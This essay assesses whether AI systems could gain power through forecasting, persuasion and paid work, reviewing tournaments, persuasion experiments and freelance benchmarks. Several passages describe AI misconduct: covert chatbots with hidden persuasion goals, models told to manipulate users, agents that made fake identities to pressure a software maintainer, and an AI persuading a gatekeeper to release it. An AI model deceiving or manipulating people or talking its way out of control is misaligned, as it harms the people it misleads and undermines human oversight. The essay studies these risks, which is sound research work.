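The superforecasters also saw the market price, so copying it can't by itself explain how Cassi's system matched them. But because both had the price, they matched only in making a small improvement on a forecast that other people had already made. Half of the market questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%, which left little to improve. Using a market price is sensible when there is one, but a strategist often has to predict things that nobody is betting on, such as how a rival will respond to a secret offer. The baseline models' results without a price suggest that this can be much harder.

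### Professionals against bots

Metaculus provides a better comparison, because it recruits a team of ten professional forecasters for each contest and hides their forecasts from the bots. The professionals have three days for each question and can see and discuss one another's forecasts, which partly meets Good Judgment's objection about people working alone. Their opponents are the ten bots with the best results on a separate set of questions. The score for a yes-or-no question that resolves yes is

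100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

A negative score means the professionals did better than the bots. The last column of the table converts each average score into a probability. This is the probability the bots would have given to an event that happened, if the professionals had given it 80%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Significant lead for professionals? | Bots' equivalent of 80% |
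|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 71.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No | 73.2% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 67.0% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes | 65.5% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 79.0% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 79.8% |

Neither 2026 season fits Good Judgment's statement in July 2026 that the professionals had won all these contests "by a large margin". The latest results, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), give a *p*-value of 0.935 for the difference between the teams, so there is no evidence that either was better. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, compared with nine of the top ten in spring. The choice of AI system also matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

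Humans and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with about fifty questions a season. Forecasters on the site gave a bot a 15% chance of winning in summer 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won a seasonal cup for the first time. Luck plays a large part in such a short contest. A bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third in spring but was 40th partway through the summer. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares such tournaments to exhibition matches, although he works with Preseen.

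The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. This is consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction so far, but we would also see it if AI were on its way past the human level. Astral Codex Ten expects it to be fairly clear within a year whether AI will surpass human forecasters, and expects a decisive answer within two.

### Does skill stop helping over long horizons?

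Strategy often requires planning years or decades ahead. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay from the era of GPT-3, Barak and Edelman argue that superior intelligence is least useful over such long periods. Distant events are more uncertain, and in a chaotic system small unknowns grow until a sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. For example, weather models easily beat simple averages for the next few days, but their advantage disappears as the forecast gets longer.

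If the error in a forecast doubles every month, a forecaster who starts with information 1,000 times more accurate can make useful forecasts only about ten months further ahead, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. Each further thousandfold improvement adds another ten months.

Barak and Edelman conclude that AI will have its greatest advantage in short-term work, meaning work that people can judge on its own merits when it is finished, such as software or the design of a bridge. Hacking, technology research and economic productivity, three of Bostrom's six capabilities, are mostly the work of engineers, scientists and middle managers. An AI engineer would therefore improve on a human engineer much more than an AI chief executive would improve on a human one. Barak and Edelman also doubt that intelligence helps much with social manipulation, which persuasion experiments can test.

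A power-seeking AI would have to compete with humans who use AI themselves. Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. The second firm has most of the same short-term abilities, so the first can outperform it only through better long-term strategy, where they expect extra intelligence to matter least. AI systems with long-term goals would therefore have to be much more powerful than humans using AI systems without such goals in order to take control.

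AI may be slow to learn long-term strategy because distant rewards are hard to reach by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward for success. If the reward comes only after *H* steps and each step has a probability *q* of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching it is (1 − *q*)*ᴴ*. With *q* at 1%, a system reaches the reward 37% of the time over 100 steps but only about 0.004% of the time over 1,000. Games avoid much of this problem because a program can return to an earlier position and try again, which is impossible in politics or business.

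Barak and Edelman's evidence from human careers is weaker. They argue that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, or about 3 standard deviations above average. On Swedish army entrance tests, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man, below doctors at about 1.2. But in the same data, chief executives' scores rise with company size, from about 0.4 at firms with 10 to 24 employees, so either intelligence helps in bigger jobs or boards think it does. We can also infer little from differences among people about a system far outside the human range.

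Readers of the essay raised two further objections. The first was that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that works, so showing that such strategies usually fail isn't enough. The logic is fair, but the AI would still have to identify that strategy in advance. The second was that science and engineering shouldn't be treated as short-term work. The mathematician Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a route to proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Many chief executives, by contrast, focus mainly on the next quarter's results.

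### Speed, scale and small advantages

A more serious problem for Barak and Edelman is that an agent may not need to predict far ahead. Astral Codex Ten reports that the founder of an AI forecasting company said his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. The best human forecasters can beat markets too, but they may spend hours finding a mispriced question and then be able to bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can bet on hundreds of markets every week.

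Repetition makes a small advantage reliable. Someone who wins 52% of even-money bets has about a one-in-three chance of being behind after 10 equal, independent bets, but only about a 3 in 100,000 chance after 10,000. None of those bets requires knowledge of the distant future. A system that made slightly better decisions about hiring, prices and purchases thousands of times a day could build up a large advantage in the same way, revising its plans as events unfolded.

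de Neufville thinks speed and thoroughness are now AI's main advantages in forecasting. He used to put more weight on judgment, but now believes that people often rely on it because a full analysis would take too long. A language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the website of Ethiopia's electoral board. This is the kind of research that lowers the best achievable Brier score, since it uncovers information that other forecasters haven't had time to find.

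Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked the Kalshi trader whether he could repeat his success. The trader said no, because his system had already taken most of the easy money and similar systems were competing for the rest. Small advantages are also much less useful when one decision outweighs all the others, as in a nuclear crisis.

Barak and Edelman would answer that people can use the same fast systems. The dispute depends on whether a human in charge adds anything or only slows the AI down. In chess, their own example, teams of a human and a computer could once beat computers playing alone, but no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would now add nothing. Forecasting hasn't reached that point. De Neufville notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If the professionals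 at Metaculus do so, the summer 2026 result was roughly a draw between AI and humans with AI, which is close to the contest Barak and Edelman have in mind.

### What short questions leave out

That draw came from questions that resolve within months, which is too soon to test Barak and Edelman's argument. ForecastBench collects longer forecasts, but few have come due. The superforecasters made theirs on 21 July 2024, so their three-year forecasts can't be scored until July 2027 and their ten-year forecasts until 2034. Cassi's leading entry is dated 10 May 2026, so only its 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts could have come due when the institute announced parity that July. If Barak and Edelman are right, the gap between good and mediocre forecasters should shrink as the horizon grows, which can be checked as the existing forecasts come due.

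Most tournament questions are also about what will happen, whereas a strategist needs to know what will happen if it takes a particular action. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

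A correct conditional forecast can still lead a strategist to choose badly if they mistake correlation for cause. A downturn, for example, might help the opposition win an election and then continue after it takes office. A forecaster could rightly say that a downturn is more likely if the opposition wins, even though its policies would not cause one.

Forecasters are also weak at predicting events without much precedent. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI did solve one, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.90. One miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but Alexander says forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. A strategist planning for a world that AI is changing would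 depend on this kind of forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute is now using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to measure the decision's effect and compare it with what an AI predicted.

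## Persuasion contests between AI and expert humans

Most plans need other people's cooperation, and Bostrom calls the ability to get it social manipulation. It covers at least five skills, and researchers have measured some much better than others. They have studied how to change opinions most thoroughly, because an experiment takes only a conversation and two questionnaires. They have also measured whether people can be persuaded to act, such as by signing a petition or giving to charity, but only when little was at stake. The evidence on building trust over days or weeks comes from very small groups. Deceiving a wary person is harder to study, and the best evidence so far comes from warning people before they talk to an AI. The ability to organize groups is harder still to judge, because persuasion experiments usually pair one persuader with one person.

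Cicero was a weak persuader in Diplomacy, but newer models do far better in ordinary conversation.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The researchers preregistered the experiments, meaning they published their plans before collecting data. The experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 "persuadees", the people to be persuaded.

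In the first three experiments, persuadees rated how much they agreed with a stance on UK policy, chatted by text with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. Each score was the average of three ratings from 0 to 100. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes, and persuadees were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI persuaders were leading models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by giving information.

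An "active control" group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic instead. People's answers can drift when they answer the same question twice, and a pleasant chat might change them too. Comparing persuadees with this group removes both effects. A 13-point effect means persuadees agreed 13 points more afterward than similar people who had talked about something else.

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
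|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top 10% | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | £24 an hour; same prizes; about £8 bonus per conversation | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour; same prizes; about £8.50 bonus per conversation; 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
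| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | As above, with about £10 bonus per conversation and 8 hours' coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

These are much better human baselines than most tests use. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a four-round tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the issues that everybody argued. The canvassers, who raise money for charities, had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. For each conversation, persuaders earned a bonus of £15 multiplied by their effect as a share of the AI's, so a persuader half as effective as the AI earned £7.50.

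AI was more persuasive than every human group. Among persuadees who had opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. No individual human had a higher estimated effect than the AI average, and the best, a coached debater, scored 9.9 points, 4.0 below AI. This individual comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most persuaders held fewer than 30 conversations and the statistical model pulls such noisy scores towards the group's average. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 individual estimates were nominally significantly above AI's, but chance alone could produce about 16.

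Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to help the debaters catch up. A coaching tool let 43 of them practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. The debaters' messages became 19% longer and contained more facts, but their improvement of 1.0 point was too small to distinguish from chance. AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 compares the debaters with AI in their own experiment, while the 4.6 in the table compares them with AI's average over three experiments.)

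### How much comes from writing faster?

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The AI produced 294 words in under a second. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some AI persuaders wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write messages of human length. Models follow length instructions only loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day. If *E* is the average length they wanted, *M* the average so far and *p* the share of the sample already collected, the new target is

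(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

For example, if the aim is 54 words and messages in the first half of the sample averaged 60, the target for the second half is 48.

When the AI was restricted to human message length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Based on average message length multiplied by the average number of turns, the unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, the restricted AI about 350 and a coached debater about 280.

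Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words help because they carry more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to persuade too. Persuadees were also bad at noticing false claims, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated only weakly (0.05) with the feeling that the persuader had lied.

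The experiment shows that length and speed matter, but the role of claims is less certain. The slowed AI made fewer claims, but persuadees also found it less enjoyable and less understanding. The coached debaters don't fit the theory very well either. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of about 4.6. Yet the coached debaters were as persuasive as a slowed AI that made about 12. Each of their claims must have been more persuasive, or they must have persuaded people in some other way.

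The chat rules also held people back where AI was strongest. Nobody could paste text, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. These rules kept AI-written messages out of the human conversations, but they also stopped debaters from using prepared paragraphs. A campaigner with a file of good answers might do better than the debaters did, and a campaigner who used AI to draft replies could presumably send as many words as the AI.

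### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment, persuadees received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation would achieve. Persuadees gave 21.3p more than the control group after talking to the AI and 6.6p more after talking to a canvasser.

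The paper's current version describes this as more than three times the effect, and an earlier version quoted by Import AI (2026) as nearly three times. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The difference of 14.7p is more reliable, with a confidence interval from 11.3p to 18.1p.

A persuader who is good at changing opinions isn't necessarily good at prompting action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions. People signed by entering their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst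 of eight for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who didn't already support the cause, but it mostly got signatures from people who did.

Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was only 0.05. With so few combinations, the true correlation could be from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate one is possible. Even so, a high score for changing opinions is weak evidence that a system can recruit helpers.

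Results also depend on the subject. In US trials described in PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, a six-minute chat moved support for a presidential candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100, compared with about 13 for AI on UK policies. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a shopping experiment with 2,012 people in which between 22% and 61% chose a sponsored book, depending on the condition. Choosing at random would have given 20%.

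Persuasion becomes manipulation when it bypasses people's reasoning, for example by exploiting fear or guilt. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants formed a view on a public policy, divided an imaginary investment between two funds or chose between two invented food supplements. A control group read one-sided information cards. The AI generally did better than the cards on policy and investment, but sometimes did worse on health.

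In the policy conversations, the researchers told some copies of the model to use manipulative tactics and gave others only a hidden goal. The first group used such tactics in 30.3% of replies and the second in 8.8%, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded. How often a model tries to manipulate people is therefore a poor guide to how well it can persuade them.

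Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked persuadees from the first three experiments to rate the same stances again five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 did. The AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People from the donation experiment got another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

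### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for an opening. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of getting used to it, the participants entered one of three groups:

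- 1,422 people used a covert version for eight weeks. It had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everybody. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the subject came up naturally.
- 1,106 people used the ordinary assistant.
- 632 people used the ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

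Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. One open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also calculated how many people would have switched sides in a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month. The covert chatbot had an effect of 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, while the open conversation had an effect of 21 percentage points. These figures are based on how many people changed sides, so we can't compare them directly with the points on Hackenburg and colleagues' 0–100 scale.

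An earlier paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), provides a way to reconcile the two studies. It separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. In its simplest form,

average effect = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

Hackenburg and colleagues made sure that the message reached every participant, so they measured only how much it persuaded people who received it. Velez and colleagues measured the combined effect of how often the message reached people and how much it persuaded them. Their covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject come up, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant after five weeks to create more openings.

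Using the covert version raised the share of people who encountered its arguments by 51 percentage points. Dividing its average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people it reached, roughly a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. So the covert version's effect was ten times smaller partly because it reached fewer people with its arguments, which accounts for a factor of two, and partly because it was less persuasive to those it reached, which accounts for a factor of about five.

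The effect may have been weak partly because it faded before the final survey. About a quarter of participants had a conversation with an opening to raise the subject within a day of that survey, and among them the effect on those reached was about 0.14. Velez and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect, because the group depends on what people chose to discuss. The messages were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one, which fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding about volume.

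Covert persuasion worked better when people were already talking about the relevant subject, so secrecy by itself doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Before the eight weeks began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the same assistant, which had hidden instructions either to take a positive view or to be balanced. The positive version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later.

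A company that wanted a larger effect could raise the subject more often or argue harder, but users would be more likely to notice. Users found even the restrained version slightly more biased than the ordinary assistant and were less willing to recommend it. But the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions and didn't train it to be more persuasive, so a determined company might do better.

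Reach matters more for some of an AI's goals than for others. To swing an election, an AI would have to persuade many people, most of whom rarely discuss politics with a chatbot. This supports Simon's argument in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that AI is unlikely to have much influence on election results soon. But in one of Bostrom's examples, an AI talks a gatekeeper into releasing it, which requires persuading only one person, who is already reading what the AI writes.

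### How far the sceptics are right

AI changed people's opinions by text about one and a half times as much as well-prepared debating champions competing for £1,000 prizes did with similar people. Kapoor and Narayanan's claim in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that people are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve therefore now looks wrong for changing opinions by text. Barak and Edelman also doubted that intelligence helps much with social manipulation.

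But AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed and volume. At human speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters, so there is no sign that it chose better arguments. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes an earlier study that tested 19 models on more than 76,000 people. According to Akbulut and colleagues, that study found that the amount of factual information in a message mattered more than the size of the model or tailoring messages to the individual. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models in experiments with 19,145 people and found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive.

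There is strong evidence that intelligence helps an AI produce relevant, well-informed replies almost instantly, but little evidence that it helps the AI find the one argument that will move a particular person. Fast, well-informed replies would be just as useful to a system seeking power as arguments tailored to each person.

Kapoor and Narayanan make a narrower prediction, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They criticize an earlier test, in which people could give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. The same objection applies to giving £1 to Save the Children. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, counts persuasion among the subjects on which their predictions are already false or soon will be. That seems premature, because none of these experiments involved persuading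 people to do something clearly bad for themselves.

A future system might also persuade people mainly by controlling what they see. The online essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that an AI often wouldn't need to lie, because it could highlight some pieces of evidence and ignore others. An assistant that summarizes all of somebody's news and email would have far more opportunity to do this than a stranger in a 14-minute chat. The covert experiment hardly tested this kind of persuasion, since the chatbot only added a sentence or two to its answers.

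### Trust, suspicion and voice

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studied trust that builds over time. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner suggested installing a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten volunteers (46%) and the human partners persuaded four (18%). The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more. Because the sample was small, the two partners recommended different apps, and the humans had only six hours' training, the result justifies a larger study but is not yet a reliable estimate.

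Suspicion helps people resist AI persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warning some of them that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side of an issue. The warning cut the change in people's views by about half. Also telling them which side the AI would take made no significant further difference. Participants had nothing to lose by agreeing, though, and the experiments didn't test the same warning with human persuaders, so it isn't clear whether suspicion would reduce AI's lead over people.

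AI agents have already tried to deceive a person outside any persuasion study. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reported that agents in an AISI test had created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project. A maintainer is probably harder to persuade than a survey participant, because the job includes rejecting bad code.

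There is very little evidence about spoken persuasion. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), an AI that spoke aloud to 24 people was more persuasive than control conversations, but the participants could also read a transcript. If AI's main advantage is that it says more, speech should reduce that advantage. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, whereas people speak at roughly 150. An AI can't talk much faster than that and still be easy to follow, and its average written message would take about two minutes to say. Talking face to face might help human persuaders further, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

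### Testing the rest of the skill

The tests below would cover most of what is missing. Each should compare AI with people experienced in persuasion, once without limits and once with both sides held to the same speed and length. Some of the people should also be able to use AI, because real opponents will.

| Gap | Possible test | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Voice and face-to-face settings | Salespeople and AI make the same case by phone; the salespeople also make it in person | Change in a real choice, compared with text |
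| Forewarned people | Participants guard a code word from a persuader they know is after it, and keep £50 if they succeed | Share who give it up |
| Rival persuaders | Two persuaders argue opposite sides to the same person, in every pairing of human and AI | Which side gains, and by how much |
| High personal stakes | A persuader advises people on a choice worth hundreds of pounds, where both options are reasonable | The option they choose, and whether they regret it |
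| Trust and lasting effects | The same pair talks every week for three months | Opinions and actions 6 and 12 months later |
| Organizing groups | An organizer has a month to get 20 strangers to finish a shared task | Number who do their part |

The code-word test is the closest to Bostrom's gatekeeper. It also addresses Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction, because giving in costs the participant money and doesn't benefit a good cause. Testers can raise the reward to see whether the persuader's success rate falls. Raising the stakes in other ways is harder because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers can't ethically cause real harm. Both options in the high-stakes test therefore have to be reasonable.

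Testing an AI and a human debater separately may not predict what happens when they argue against each other in front of the same person. If the AI moves people 13 points one way and the debater moves them 8 points the other way, subtraction predicts a net gain of 5 points for the AI. But the debater might need to discredit only a few of the AI's 37 claims to make the rest less convincing. Two equally good AI systems might cancel each other out, or leave people too confused to change their minds.

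Tests of lasting effects need many participants. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up included 2,782 people, yet the confidence interval for AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points still ran from 0.5 to 2.4. Testers should also approach some people without paying them to listen, and record how many reply and how long they stay. Multiplying the share who stay by the effect on them would give the persuader's effect on everyone it tried to reach.

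## Paid work and running a business

An agent that can't persuade people to help it can pay them instead, which is why economic productivity is on Bostrom's list. Economists call a technology productive if it raises output, but the term is narrower here and refers to how much an agent seeking power can earn and then spend as it chooses. An AI model could make a million companies more efficient and still have nothing to spend, because the gains would go to the companies, their customers and the model's developer. A much weaker model could rent computers and hire people if it controlled a bank account and made a small profit.

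Most tests cover only the first step towards this, doing work that somebody would pay for. A few check whether an AI can keep a business going for months. None of them examines whether the AI would control the profits, which depends on its owners and the law as well as its skill.

### Comparing AI's work with an expert's

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of professional work. The test covers 44 mostly computer-based occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

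For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. The experts judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in 2025, to be at least as good as the human's 47.6% of the time.

That figure makes the AI look closer to the professionals than it is, because ties count in its favour. If AI and human work were equally good and a tenth of comparisons were ties, the AI would score 55%, so parity is somewhat above 50%. Graders also agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and they could sometimes guess who had done the work, for example because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

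The test's more serious limitation is that the request contains everything the model needs to know. In most jobs, workers have to find out what the client or boss wants, and the models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. However, a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files carefully raised its win rate by 5 percentage points, and raised the share of runs in which it looked at its own output from 15% to 97%.

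Newer tests of professional work give very different scores depending on the tasks. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a top score of 75.5%, for Claude Sonnet 5.5, on multi-hour assignments in investment banking, corporate law and consulting. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reported a top score of only 12% in early November on a test that includes chip design, materials science and quantitative trading. They think choosing tasks by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, is a mistake, because they expect most early AI revenue to come from a few fields where the best models earn back their high price. Focusing on those fields is a reasonable way to test an agent that is trying to make money, since it can specialize in whatever pays best.

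The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score like that may not translate into earnings, because a client may pay nothing to a freelancer who delivers two-thirds of what was asked for. Hong (2026) describes a second round in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of the six newer and older models in it met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

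### Freelance projects a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) scores projects in this all-or-nothing way. It uses 240 completed projects, most of them past work bought from freelancers, in fields ranging from architecture and animation to audio editing and data analysis. The professionals spent a median of 11.5 hours on each project and charged a median of $200, but a few large jobs raise the means to 28.9 hours and $632.60.

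An agent receives the client's brief and input files and has to produce everything the brief asks for. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement would be high even by chance because nearly everything failed. Two people who each rejected a random 97% of the work would agree 94% of the time.

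In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. These were worth $1,720 out of $143,991, or 1.2%, so it succeeded mainly on cheaper jobs. More than a third of all the agents' submissions were incomplete (one was an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes), and nearly a fifth had corrupted files.

Scores have risen quickly since then. The mid-2026 figures below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figures come from Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

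| Date | Best Anthropic model | Best OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 2.1% | GPT-5: 1.7% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5: 15.8% | GPT-5.5: 6.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2: 41.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 20.8% |

Part of the rise by mid-2026 may reflect better elicitation. The testers gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized its work until it improved. They also raised the spending limit for Fable 5 to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. Their results don't separate the effect of these changes from the effect of better models.

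The index probably understates what an agent could earn, because many clients would accept slightly worse work at a tenth of the price. But it also leaves out work that involves talking to the client or joining a team, which pushes the estimate too high. Hinchcliffe rightly warns that a score of 41.3% doesn't mean AI could replace 41.3% of jobs.

### Why checking decides the profit

How much money would an agent make with a success rate like these? Here is an invented example. An agent takes on 100 projects at $600 each. Every project costs $5 to run and $60 for a person to check, and clients pay only for acceptable work. If *s* is the success rate, *p* the price, *r* the running cost and *c* the checking cost, the agent's gain from *n* projects is

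*n* × (*s* × *p* − *r* − *c*)

At a 30% success rate, the agent's profit is 100 × ($180 − $65) = $11,500. At 10%, it loses $500, because 100 × ($60 − $65) = −$500. It breaks even at a success rate of 65/600, or about 10.8%. The rest of the table keeps the success rate at 30% and changes one other variable at a time.

| Invented case | Income | Costs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% success | $18,000 | $6,500 | $11,500 |
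| 10% success | $6,000 | $6,500 | −$500 |
| Price is $200 | $6,000 | $6,500 | −$500 |
| Running cost is $150 | $18,000 | $21,000 | −$3,000 |
| Checker misses 14 bad deliverables, and each costs $500 in compensation | $18,000 | $13,500 | $4,500 |
| Agent takes only the 30 projects it will complete | $18,000 | $1,950 | $16,050 |

Checking the work makes up $60 of the $65 cost. Without checking, the agent could break even with a success rate below 1%, but only if clients accepted about a hundred bad deliverables for every good one.

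The Center for AI Safety built a cheap AI checker, but it was far too lenient. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators passed 6.25%, so at least 65% of the work it passed was unacceptable. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was untextured and misshapen. A checker has to open the model in the right software to notice this, and AI agents are still weak at using such software.

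The last row shows how much an agent would gain by knowing its own limits, but judging those limits is also difficult. Agents tend to be overly optimistic about their work. They also can't avoid failure just by choosing short projects, because success didn't fall as projects got longer in the mid-2026 tests. A model may take minutes to make digital art that would take a person hours, but be unable to transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

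The rows with a price of $200 and a running cost of $150 take those figures from the median project price and Fable 5's spending limit. If Fable 5.2 also spent $150 per project, its 41.3% success rate would earn $3,780 on 100 projects at $600 but lose money at the median price of $200. Actual spending may be lower, since $150 was a maximum and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price than for the previous version. A higher success rate doesn't guarantee a profit if the better model costs more to run.

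The same formula gives a company's savings when it tries AI first and has an employee redo whatever fails, if *p* is what the employee's work would have cost. Patwardhan and colleagues found that such arrangements could save time and money. The savings go to the company, though, rather than to the AI.

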